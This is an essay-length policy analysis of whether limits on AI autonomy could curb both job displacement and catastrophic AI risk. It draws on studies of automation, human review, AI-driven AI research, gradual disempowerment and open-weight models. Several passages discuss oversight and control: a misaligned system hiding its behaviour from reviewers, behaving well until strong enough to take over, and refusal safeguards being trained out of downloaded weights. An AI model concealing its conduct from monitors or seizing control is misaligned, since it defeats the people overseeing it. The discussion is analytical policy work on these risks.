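Retraining and income support don't change AI itself, whereas limits on autonomy would change how developers build it or how employers use it. Autonomy is a system's ability to carry out long tasks without human involvement. A chatbot that drafts one letter on request has little autonomy, while an agent that opens an insurance claim, checks the policy, writes to the customer and pays out has a lot. An insurer that buys such an agent needs fewer claims handlers. The agent is also harder to oversee, because nobody sees most of what it does.

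AI agents are quickly gaining autonomy. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes. The length of task that AI can reliably complete alone has lately been doubling about every four months, down from every seven, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### Why one limit might serve both ends

Suppose an agent's job takes 1,000 steps, each step has a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake, and a person spends five minutes on every check. If the person checks after every $n$ steps, then

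$$\text{paid time} = \frac{5{,}000}{n} \text{ minutes} \qquad \text{chance of a mistake between checks} = 1 - 0.999^{n}$$

Checking an AI agent's work every 10 steps takes a person more than eight hours, with a 1% chance of a mistake between one check and the next. A single check at the end takes five minutes, but by then there is a 63% chance that the agent has made at least one mistake. The agent makes as many mistakes on average either way, but with frequent checks a person can correct one before the agent sends money or deletes a file.

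So fewer checks mean less human work and more unsupervised damage. The argument for limiting autonomy for both reasons runs roughly as follows:

1. AI replaces workers mainly by doing whole tasks without them.
2. The longer a system works alone, the more harm it can do before anyone notices.
3. A law can require developers or employers to keep a person in the task.
4. That person will notice serious mistakes and be able to stop them.
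5. The law covers the systems that could cause a catastrophe, including those a developer runs in-house.

It is fairly clear that unsupervised AI systems can do more harm than supervised ones, and governments already require a person in some kinds of work. It is less certain that such rules would protect jobs or keep AI under control, because a tool can eliminate jobs without taking over anyone's whole task, a bored supervisor can miss a disaster, and most workplace rules don't cover a developer's own research.

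### Do the losses fall where AI works alone?

There is some evidence that they do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the full paper behind the payroll figures, uses data on what people ask Claude to do. Anthropic sorts these requests into automation, where people hand a task over, and assistance, where they use Claude as a helper. The paper compares occupations on three measures at once: how much people use Claude for that kind of work, how much of that use is automation, and how much is assistance.

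Among workers aged 22 to 25, an increase of one standard deviation in automation (a fairly large difference between occupations) was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth between November 2022 and June 2026. The association weakened steadily with age. Assistance was not associated with such losses, and among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with about 2.4 points more growth.

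Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this age pattern their most direct evidence about how AI affects jobs. It fits the idea that AI replaces beginners where it works alone and helps experienced people where it works with them. But the evidence relies on how Claude sorted requests made to it, and the pattern for assistance is mixed in more recent usage data. Occupations where people automate a lot may also differ from others in ways the comparison doesn't capture.

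Businesses appear to prefer automation. Nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. A limit on autonomy would therefore affect much of what companies now buy.

The line between automation and assistance is hard to draw, however. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 programming sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude assists the programmer in charge, but it may replace the junior colleague who used to carry out that programmer's plans.

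### Tools for workers, tools without autonomy, and a predictor

Economists worried about jobs and researchers worried about control have both proposed building a different kind of AI. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They illustrate it with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. One guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through a repair. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, and a third teaches them to service spacecraft, which hardly anyone does yet.

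All three tools keep a person beside the aircraft, but the first would cut mechanics' pay because airlines would no longer need their training. A law that only required a human in the hangar would not prevent that pay cut. In the paper, only technologies that create new expert tasks, such as the spacecraft tool, count as unambiguously pro-worker. Even the diagnostic tool could hurt experienced mechanics by letting novices compete with them.

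Acemoglu and colleagues would use incentives to encourage such tools rather than ban automation, which they consider often useful. Their nine policy ideas include using public spending on health care and education to shape what developers build, directing research grants towards human-AI collaboration, and ending tax rules that favour software over staff. They also want looser licensing rules, so that a nurse practitioner with good software could do some of a doctor's work. This would conflict with many laws that reserve decisions for a particular profession.

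Critics doubt that governments can do a good job of steering AI toward helping workers. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI* argues that officials can't know in advance whether a tool will help workers or replace them, or what later inventions it will make possible. Joshua Gans, the economist who modelled learning about AI's harms, complains that he can't tell from the paper what pro-worker AI is. The objection is strong against regulating whole models, since an employer can use the same model to help one marketing designer and replace another. It is weaker when a hospital pays for a particular tool, because the hospital can see who uses it.

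The paper's argument also depends on AI being too unreliable to do most expert work without experts. That assumption was more plausible in February 2026 than it is now, when the best model completes about 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. If agents become reliable, employers will have less reason to choose the collaborative version, so the incentives would have to be larger.

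Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, is mainly concerned with catastrophe. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the most acute danger comes from combining autonomy, generality (competence at many kinds of task) and intelligence (expert-level ability). The same combination would allow AI to replace people wholesale. He would impose few requirements on systems with at most one of these properties, and would require registration and safety audits for those with two. Systems with all three would need official approval before training and strong evidence of safety before deployment. Today's best agents would probably fall into this last group.

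He would also ban any model trained with more than $10^{27}$ operations, or running at more than $10^{20}$ operations per second, until countries agreed to lift the limits. By Jared Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of the training limit. So for now the approval rules would have more effect than the cap.

Aguirre would exempt a self-driving car from his strictest liability rules because it is autonomous but narrow. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that could only handle insurance claims. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he expects far fewer jobs to disappear wholesale under his limits but still thinks "huge labor displacement" is probable, so he also suggests some form of universal basic income or assets.

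Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, would go further and build a system with no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains what it observes and estimates how likely things are, but doesn't act. Its main uses would be helping human scientists, checking the actions of other AI agents, and helping researchers build more capable AI.

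LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, published a formal safety argument for the design in July 2026. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) describes two central features. First, the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it need not absorb human aims from human text. Second, training never rewards it for what happens in the world after it gives an answer, so it has no incentive to shape events. Under the argument's stated assumptions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous hidden goal. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or agents built on top of the predictor, which LawZero is now researching.

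| Proposal | Permits | Forbids or discourages | For a claims handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-worker AI | All kinds of AI, including automation | Discourages automation through taxes, grants and public purchasing | Better tools, if insurers choose them |
| Tool AI | Narrow, weak or passive systems; autonomous general experts only with approval | Bans models above the compute limits | Some protection, but not from a narrow claims agent |
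| Scientist AI | Predictions, explanations and checks on other agents | Excludes goals and actions from the design, without a legal ban | No direct protection |

Scientist AI could even speed up job displacement, as could other safety work that makes agents reliable enough to run unsupervised. As a checker, it would do the human supervisor's job of estimating the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

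### A doctor's signature and a driver's seat

The most direct way to keep people in the work is to require them by law. A California law that took effect in January 2025 does this for some medical decisions. A health insurer there can't let software alone refuse or delay care on the ground that the patient doesn't need it. A doctor or another qualified health professional has to make that decision.

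How much this protects anyone depends on how long the doctor spends on it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests flagged by software over two months, taking an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputed the account and described the software as a simple sorting tool for routine, low-cost procedures. At that speed, the doctors' work on 300,000 cases comes to

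$$300{,}000 \times 1.2 \text{ seconds} = 100 \text{ hours}$$

Spending ten minutes on each case would take 50,000 hours, about a year's work for 25 people, and would give the doctor time to open the patient's file. A law that requires only a signature protects neither the job nor the safeguard, because both depend on how long the doctor spends on each case. Even a stricter law would do little for the claims handler, who isn't a doctor and mostly handles the paperwork around the decision.

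Rules for self-driving trucks show a different weakness. In 2023 and again in 2024, California's legislature passed bills, with strong support from the Teamsters union, that would have required a trained person aboard any autonomous vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Such a law would protect one job per truck, even if the person aboard had almost nothing to do.

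People pay less attention when they have almost nothing to do. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with a safety driver behind the wheel hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. Requiring a person in the car had preserved a job without providing the protection that justified the requirement.

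A truck's driving software could kill people in a crash, but it can't design a virus or copy itself out of a laboratory. Keeping a driver aboard would therefore have almost no effect on catastrophic risk, even if the driver never looked away.

Medical experiments suggest that trained people who are trying hard also defer to machines. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong.

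People do add something in other settings. Acemoglu and colleagues note that some human-AI pairs do better than either partner alone, while others do worse. A 2024 review they cite, by Vaccaro, Almaatoq and Malone, combined 106 experiments and found that pairs did worse on average than the better of the two partners. Pairing tended to help where the person was better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. If that holds more widely, human checks will add less to accuracy as AI improves, just when employers will most want to remove them.

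Checking for signs that a system is acting against its operators is harder. Such behaviour may be rare, and a misaligned system might try to hide it. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong in 10,000 cases will struggle to read the next one carefully. Airport screeners have the same problem, so X-ray machines sometimes insert a fake image of a weapon to test whether they notice. A law on AI could require similar tests, set a minimum time per case and give reviewers the power to stop the system. These requirements would make the check more useful and create more paid work.

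### Letting AI do AI research

Limits on using AI for AI research are the clearest overlap between the two sets of remedies. They would keep people in a job that AI is taking over and slow the process by which AI helps build stronger AI. They would also apply during development and internal use, which an office rule can't cover.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude's judgement also improved in an internal test described by The Next Web. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of next step held up against a human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

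An outside assessment followed in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and took no payment. They estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

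On those figures, the pace without the additional help from AI would be

$$1.9 - 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.2$$

times the old rate. A rule that removed this help would stretch a year's progress to about 19 months. Unlike a tax on training compute, which delays progress once, it would slow progress for as long as it lasted. The effect could be larger, because researchers were already getting some help from AI during the earlier period.

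The estimate is shaky, though. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate either, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

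Few people have proposed a specific limit on AI's role in AI research. Aguirre comes closest, suggesting in a note that governments forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, his first concern was AI building the next generation of AI, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic has also said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development, according to The Decoder, but that option is not a rule about who does the research. Under the SAFE AI Act, a regulator could limit the inputs to AI development, perhaps including AI's own labour. Sanders and Casar's ban would instead forbid superintelligence itself.

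Bengio and colleagues would not want to ban all use of AI in AI research. They consider it particularly dangerous to use agents to build smarter AI, and offer Scientist AI as a safer way to do the same work. If Scientist AI succeeded, AI research might become less likely to go wrong while still speeding up, so office workers would face competition from stronger models just as soon.

A workable rule would have to define the activity it covers, and Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. A ban on AI-written code would cover most of the code Anthropic produces and would be very disruptive. A limit on acceleration would be impractical, since METR spent eleven weeks inside the company and was still unsure whether the pace was nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It would be easier to check a rule that required a person to choose each major experiment and review the result before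 the next one began. An inspector could compare the developer's records of those decisions with its logs of what the agents did.

Such a rule would do little at first, because people still make many of these decisions, but it would matter more as AI took over the rest. Let $h$ be the share of today's research time that people must continue to provide at their normal speed, and suppose AI does everything else $k$ times faster. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

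$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

If people must do a fifth of the work, measured by the time it takes now, and AI does the rest 100 times faster, research goes about five times faster. If their reviews become a formality and their share falls to a fiftieth, it goes about 34 times faster. A developer could also hire more reviewers to work in parallel, which would create jobs but make the rule less effective at slowing research.

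Human review also has limits. TokenFeed reports that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the problems that Anthropic's human reviewers missed. A sensible rule would allow this extra check but still require a person to understand and approve the work.

This rule would directly protect few jobs, because frontier developers have very few employees compared with the office workers their models could replace. A claims handler would benefit mainly because stronger models would arrive later, as they would under a pause.

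### An assistant that halves a team

A tool can eliminate jobs without any autonomy. Imagine an assistant that doubles the number of claims a person can handle, though the person still reads and decides every one. If savings on labour pass fully into the price, and $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%, then

$$\frac{\text{jobs after}}{\text{jobs before}} = 2^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

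This is exactly what $\varepsilon$ measures for small price changes, and the formula assumes that $\varepsilon$ stays constant for larger ones. With $\varepsilon = 2$, a team of ten grows to 20 because cheaper work attracts so many customers. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it stays at ten. For claims handling, $\varepsilon$ is probably near zero, since pipes don't burst more often when an insurer processes claims more cheaply, and the team shrinks to about five.

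The insurer would comply with any rule that required a person to decide each claim. Preventing the job losses would require a different rule, such as a minimum number of staff or a limit on cases per person, and neither would make the model less dangerous.

Misuse is a more serious gap, because the person giving the instructions may be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could ask a Scientist AI how to build a new weapon, carry out the step it suggests, report the result and ask what to do next. In this case, the system would never act for itself, and a person would approve every step.

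Keep The Future Human makes a related point about chemical weapons. Someone with enough money can already try to hire chemists to make them, but the chemists may refuse or go to the police. An AI tool could do the same work without objecting. Replacing the chemists would therefore remove a check on the crime, and keeping one human in the loop would not restore it if that human was the criminal. The tool's developer would have to make it refuse such requests and control who could modify it, since anyone who can alter a powerful model can probably remove its safeguards.

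## If mass job loss is itself a route to catastrophe, what changes?

Companies and governments need millions of people to do their work, and those people can protect others by striking, resigning or disobeying, as a chemist does by refusing to help make a weapon. If AI did the work, that protection would disappear. Some researchers therefore argue that mass job loss could by itself cause a catastrophe, in which people would permanently lose control of their future even if nobody misused a model and no model resisted human control.

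If they are right, job loss would be a step on the way to catastrophe, so keeping people in work could be a safety measure. The comparison with ozone depletion would then no longer fit, because crop damage and skin cancer are separate harms with the same cause.

### How people could lose control without a rebellion

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

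1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because firms and states can't function without human work.
3. If AI does the work, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their deliberate choices count for less as well.
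4. Firms and states already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The losses spread. A company that grows rich by automating can spend the money on lobbying for laws that let it automate more.
6. In the end, people can't command resources or change decisions, and may not be able to secure even food and shelter.

A state depends on its citizens for taxes and to staff its offices, courts, police and army. A government that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, perhaps because they have relatives in it. The government would not have that worry with armed drones. Kulveit and colleagues think the state's dependence on its citizens may protect people more than elections do, though it is harder to notice because no state has ever been without it.

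Nobody has to plan any of this. An insurer automates because its rivals do, and a government automates its offices because that is cheaper. People could even live well on dividends or benefits for a long time while having less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worst version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people end up like the horses in Noah Smith's example.

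### What oil money did to governments

Some states already depend little on their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future automated economy with rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil.

The argument is about what a government gains by looking after people. Suppose it spends $15,000 on a year of schooling that raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $100,000. At a 25% tax rate, it gets back $25,000. If AI does most skilled work and the same year of schooling adds only $20,000 to earnings, the government gets back $5,000, which is $10,000 less than it spent. It may still pay for the schooling because parents demand it.

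Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* describes two decades of research linking oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slower growth. But oil states vary a lot. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and had each been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Irwin and colleagues list Oman among the states where oil has left most people in abject poverty, but on this evidence it is closer to a counterexample.

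The political scientists Eibl and Hertog think that oil-rich autocrats share oil money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt this would work with advanced AI, because surveillance and autonomous weapons could make a revolt hopeless. Norway used its oil money well, but it was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found the oil. Unlike oil, AI doesn't run out, so a government living on AI revenue would have less reason to develop other industries.

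Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A government can check its revenue sources every year, which makes them easier to monitor than a model's hidden aims. But Norway shows that a government can get a large share of its revenue from oil without neglecting its people.

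### Would people let it happen?

The obvious objection is that people who lose their jobs can still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, relies on this, noting that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Welfare states are further evidence, since pensioners do little paid work and governments go on paying them.

But pensioners live among workers who pay taxes, have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves. No country has yet run a welfare state in which hardly any voters work. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to matter less if AI drafts the laws, implements them and shapes the news that voters see. Their reply is persuasive for a weak democracy, where leaders already ignore voters when they can, and less persuasive for a country like Norway.

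The objection about property is harder to answer. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, points out that if wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. It adds that if AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%. It also asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power if they had truthful AI to warn them. It rates a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what its makers intend, as about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

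In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's co-authors said that shareholders, and even many chief executives, understand little of what their companies do. A critic answered that companies still mostly serve their shareholders, and asked for a story in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI rather than shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. The request is reasonable because the paper describes where people might end up in much more detail than how they would get there.

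The difference between those two endings matters less to a claims handler with no shares, who would lose influence in both. If nobody could ever remove the few people in charge, nearly everyone would have permanently lost control.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) instead criticises such scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out conflict and organised resistance. The towns that voted against data centres in November are an example of such resistance, although most opponents had other worries. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that people can deal with a slow problem as it develops, when they will understand it better and have AI to help.

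Whether workers can wait to act depends on how quickly they lose the means to respond. Office workers can strike today, but a strike would have no effect once AI has replaced them. So some preparation has to happen while employers still need them.

A faster catastrophe could also come before job loss gradually disempowers people. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong objected that AI able to do every job can also do the jobs involved in making weapons. People would have to survive that danger first, so concern about gradual disempowerment can't replace testing or limits on dangerous models.

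Taken together, the objections make it fairly unlikely that everyone will lose control unless AI is also misaligned. They are much weaker against the possibility that a small group will hold nearly all the power, which is likely enough for governments to plan against.

### Which measures would gain or lose value?

| Measure | Effect on catastrophic risk otherwise | If job loss is a route to catastrophe |
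|---|---|---|
| Retraining | No direct effect | Useful while employers still need people for some work |
| Income support | No direct effect | Pays for necessities, but leaves people dependent on whoever pays |
| Tax on AI use | Little at the rates now proposed | Supports people, but makes the government less reliant on their earnings |
| Shares for citizens | Depends on the votes attached | Gives people some power, provided nobody can easily take the shares away |
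| Rules requiring a human decision | Helps if the person can spot and stop mistakes | Most valuable in the army, police and courts |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Can stop some dangerous models | Misses this danger, since a harmless model can still replace people |
| Compute limits and pauses | Can delay dangerous models | Also give people time to organise while they are still needed |

The case for tools that make workers more valuable changes most. Drago and Laine want developers to extend the period in which people and AI do different parts of the same work, so that more people can build savings, skills and businesses before AI can do everything. In April 2025 they noted that, on the trend at the time, it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. At the faster pace of recent models, the same progress would take about four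 years, leaving much less time than they hoped.

Workers' power depends on whether anyone needs them. A law requiring a driver in every self-driving truck preserves wages, but the trucks can run without drivers, so a strike would stop them only while the law remained in force. A shortage of nurses gives nurses power that does not depend on a law. Soldiers, police officers and judges are a special case because keeping people in those roles would preserve their ability to refuse illegal orders, even though it would save few jobs compared with office work.

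Keeping people necessary also has drawbacks. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that well-aligned AI could make better decisions than people do, so refusing to hand over any decisions might be a serious mistake. Kulveit and colleagues admit that firms will try to evade costly limits and that countries without limits may grow richer and more powerful. They regard these limits mostly as stopgaps.

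Income support has a different weakness. Leicht observes in *AI & Jobs* that a government could stop paying a basic income once people had lost their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues add that payments give a state that once needed its citizens' taxes economic power over them. It would still be foolish to let people go hungry to keep them independent. But they would be safer with several sources of income and the constitutional right to support that Drago and Laine suggest than with one payment that a government could cancel in its next budget.

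Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax now, before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. Acting early makes sense, but if the tax raised a lot of money, the government would come to depend on AI revenue much as Saudi Arabia depends on oil. The law would need to send the money directly to citizens and make that hard to undo.

### Inequality can fall while people lose nearly everything

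Standard economic analysis can miss this danger. In their survey of redistribution policies, Growiec and colleagues describe a future in which AI seizes all the capital, then assume in the rest of their analysis that people avoid it. They also describe a milder future in which AI systems own a growing part of the economy and use the proceeds for their own purposes. In their equations, an AI owner affects inequality within a country in the same way as a foreign owner.

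Suppose a worker earns $20,000 in wages, and an owner earns the same wages plus $180,000 from capital. The owner has ten times as much income. If AI systems take over nine-tenths of the capital, the owner's income falls to

$$\$20{,}000 + \frac{\$180{,}000}{10} = \$38{,}000$$

The owner now has less than twice as much as the worker, so inequality has fallen sharply. But their combined income has fallen from $220,000 to $58,000, and AI systems control most of the economy. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge the loss of income and leave what happens to the human part of the economy outside the scope of their paper. Their ranking of policies is useful for deciding how to divide income among people, but it can't show which policies would keep people in charge.

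The survey's treatment of permits has the same limit. Under "Plan A", a proposal by Larsen and colleagues that the survey discusses, countries would cap the total production of robots and compute, sell permits to the highest bidders and pay the revenue to citizens. In the survey's equations, this amounts to a tax on capital that funds a basic income. For safety, a cap and a tax are quite different, because only the cap sets a maximum on production. Plan A would both pay people and limit AI, although it would depend on countries enforcing the cap together.

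### Compute for everyone

Universal basic compute, which Sam Altman of OpenAI has promoted, would give everyone a share of computing power instead of money. People could sell their share or use it to run AI that works for them. Leicht thinks this might be more durable than a basic income, because compute is a productive asset. But he doubts it would win votes, since few people now think of compute as something they need.

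Its value would depend on how much compute there was. In the larger of the two economies used to illustrate Restrepo's falling labour share, machines do $10^{26}$ operations per second, and it takes $10^{15}$ to replicate each of a billion workers. If the government divided a tenth of the machines' compute equally among them, each worker would get

$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{9}} = 10^{16}$$

operations per second, worth ten times their own wage. With a hundredth as many machines, the share would be worth a tenth of their wage. So the policy would pay most when people's own work mattered least, but it would do little for a claims handler who lost a job early on.

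A cloud company would probably run the recipients' chips in a data centre, where it could refuse requests for help with a weapon. It could also cut off a journalist or a union if the government told it to. People worried about misuse want the company to be able to cut users off, which is what people worried about concentrated power fear.

Open-weight models have no central operator, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the model on their own machines without permission. Drago and Laine favour open models partly because of price. If a system that could do most of a skilled job cost $20,000 a year, a company could afford to replace an employee with it, but the employee might be unable to buy one and start a competing business. Free models would put downward pressure on that price. Drago and Laine also argue that a rogue AI would find it harder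 to take over the world if many other people had capable AI, unless it could improve itself extremely fast.

### A dangerous model that anyone can download

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that is good at office work but can also help someone attack computers or create a virus. Ten million people would each gain $100 a year from using it, for a total of $1 billion a year.

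Start with the virus. If one user in a million wants to start a pandemic, there are ten such people. Suppose the model raises each one's chance of succeeding in a given year by one percentage point, and that a pandemic would kill a million people. The expected number of extra deaths is

$$10 \times 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 100{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

At $10 million per death, that is a loss of $1 trillion a year, a thousand times the benefit. Drago and Laine note that a would-be attacker also needs materials and laboratory skills, so one percentage point may be far too high. Even at a hundredth of a percentage point, the loss would be ten times the benefit.

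The calculation for computer attacks could give the opposite result. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a criminal, and the model gives each of them a 10% chance per year of doing $5 million in damage that they could not have done before. The expected loss is $500 million, half the benefit. Defenders could also use the model to find and repair weaknesses. But a single attack on a power grid could cost far more than $5 million. Drago and Laine think the biggest danger may lie in old software that runs physical infrastructure and that its owners barely understand.

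These numbers are invented, but they show why one rule for every open model would be a mistake. The biology skills add almost nothing to most people's income. A bookkeeper who wants to compete with a large firm has no use for a model that can design viruses. Withholding those skills would therefore do workers very little harm and might prevent a disaster.

Training the model to refuse would not be enough, since anyone with the weights can probably train the refusals away. The developer could leave the most dangerous biology out of the training data. A determined expert might still add it later, but would need to find the material and know how to use it. If testers found that the model could still substantially help someone cause a pandemic, the developer should keep the weights private and offer the model's office skills through a service with safeguards, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable.

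Hacking skills are harder to remove from a model, because people earn money using the same skills to write and repair software. Delaying publication of the weights seems better than banning it permanently. Defenders could have the model first, as the partners in Project Glasswing did, and the developer could publish the weights once the defenders had fixed the worst weaknesses. The first group would have to include small hospitals and water companies, or the delay would mostly protect firms that were already well defended.

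Drago and Laine would rather make the world safer for open models than restrict them. They propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring sewage for new diseases, cleaning indoor air with ultraviolet light and using AI to rewrite vulnerable software. These defences are worth building in any case. But a developer may finish a dangerous model before the defences are ready, and nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them. A government that delayed the release could still allow it later.

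### When safety rules create the power that workers fear

Strict control of AI is also dangerous. Drago and Laine warn that confining AI to a few laboratories or a national project could give a small group command of both the economy and the technology, with no way to remove that group if it became corrupt. They expect governments to want such control most after a large AI-enabled attack, when voters are frightened. One of their examples is a plan by the campaign group PauseAI for a global body with power over the training of fairly small models. PauseAI concedes that centralising AI could make a takeover more dangerous.

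Drago and Laine's warning applies most strongly to a single national project, which would build stronger AI and keep it from everyone else. It applies less to a pause, because a pause that worked would leave nobody with a stronger model, although the enforcing agency would gain some power. They treat the two policies as much the same, which makes the choice between safety and liberty look starker than it is.

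Even ordinary testing can favour large companies. A $10 million assessment would take 0.1% of the revenue of a developer with $10 billion in sales, but all the revenue of one with $10 million. A regulator could reduce this advantage by exempting models clearly too weak to be dangerous and by charging small developers less. It should not exempt a dangerous model just because its maker is small, since a virus created with that model's help would spread just as fast as one created with a large company's model.

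Rules on what happens inside AI developers could reduce both dangers. Outside inspectors monitoring internal use could check for misaligned models and for executives using a powerful model to gain unfair control over markets or politics. Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards, which would make it harder for a misaligned system to acquire resources and would keep a person answerable for each decision. A rule that only blocked release would instead leave a developer as the sole user of its best model, as Anthropic was in July, and everyone else would have to rely on the developer's own account of how it was using that model.

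## Can one political coalition carry both sets of demands?

Retraining a displaced claims handler as a nurse doesn't make a dangerous AI model safer, but the union that fought for the nursing course might use its members, money and votes to support a bill restraining the model's developer. Support for one measure can therefore help another with quite different effects pass Congress. But winning one can also reduce the other's chances if it leaves people with less reason to fight for the other.

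### Unemployment as the warning

Sterri and Skjelbred make the boldest case for an alliance in *Automation and Its Discontents*. They build on the work of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who argue that humanity may need a lasting ban on advanced AI research to survive, and that the public won't support one until it has seen AI do serious harm. The three philosophers suggest that campaigners use accidents to build support for a ban. They also worry that ordinary safety work makes a ban less likely, because it prevents the small disasters that might alert people to the danger.

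Sterri and Skjelbred think accidents are an unreliable way to build support for a ban on frontier AI research. A company can describe a small accident as a glitch that it has fixed, and a very large one may come too late. A misaligned system might also behave well until it was strong enough to take over, giving no warning. They think job loss is more dependable because it is likely to happen anyway, can't be passed off as a glitch, and affects people who would never join a campaign about extinction. Unions already know how to organise these people. If unemployment rose sharply around the world, Sterri and Skjelbred would expect labour movements to coordinate across borders and demand that governments sign and enforce a global ban. Workers would want AI frozen at a level where it couldn't take their jobs, and the freeze would incidentally protect everyone from far more powerful systems.

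The plan depends on job losses coming quickly. If they come slowly, people find other work and governments calm the rest with small concessions. Those who lose out may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." They draw the uncomfortable conclusion that, in the short run, their reasoning might favour speeding up automation and opposing whatever softens it, including labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and a basic income.

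### Would the anger come, and in time?

Kim and Pelc's study of trade gives some support to the claim that softening job loss reduces demand for restrictions, but the rest of the plan has weaker support.

Job losses from AI have so far been slow and hard to see, and they seem to come mostly from reduced hiring. Graduates who are never hired have no colleagues to strike with. By Sterri and Skjelbred's own account, this kind of displacement is the least likely to start a movement.

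Anger also doesn't easily turn into action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictitious politician's statement that automation and AI would destroy jobs and that government should protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% of the sample signed when given a link to the real petition on Change.org. Of those who signed, 52% chose a balanced petition for both promoting AI and protecting workers, and 36% chose the pessimistic one. Reading a statement is much milder than losing a job, so real unemployment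 might move more people to act. Still, an international ban would need far more support than these signatures show.

The most serious objection is that the backlash would come too late, because a model can become dangerous long before employers have reorganised their work around it. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that frontier models are so expensive that investors will stop funding them unless they see a business case. Developers therefore have to sell products along the way, so rapid automation should arrive before models threaten human survival.

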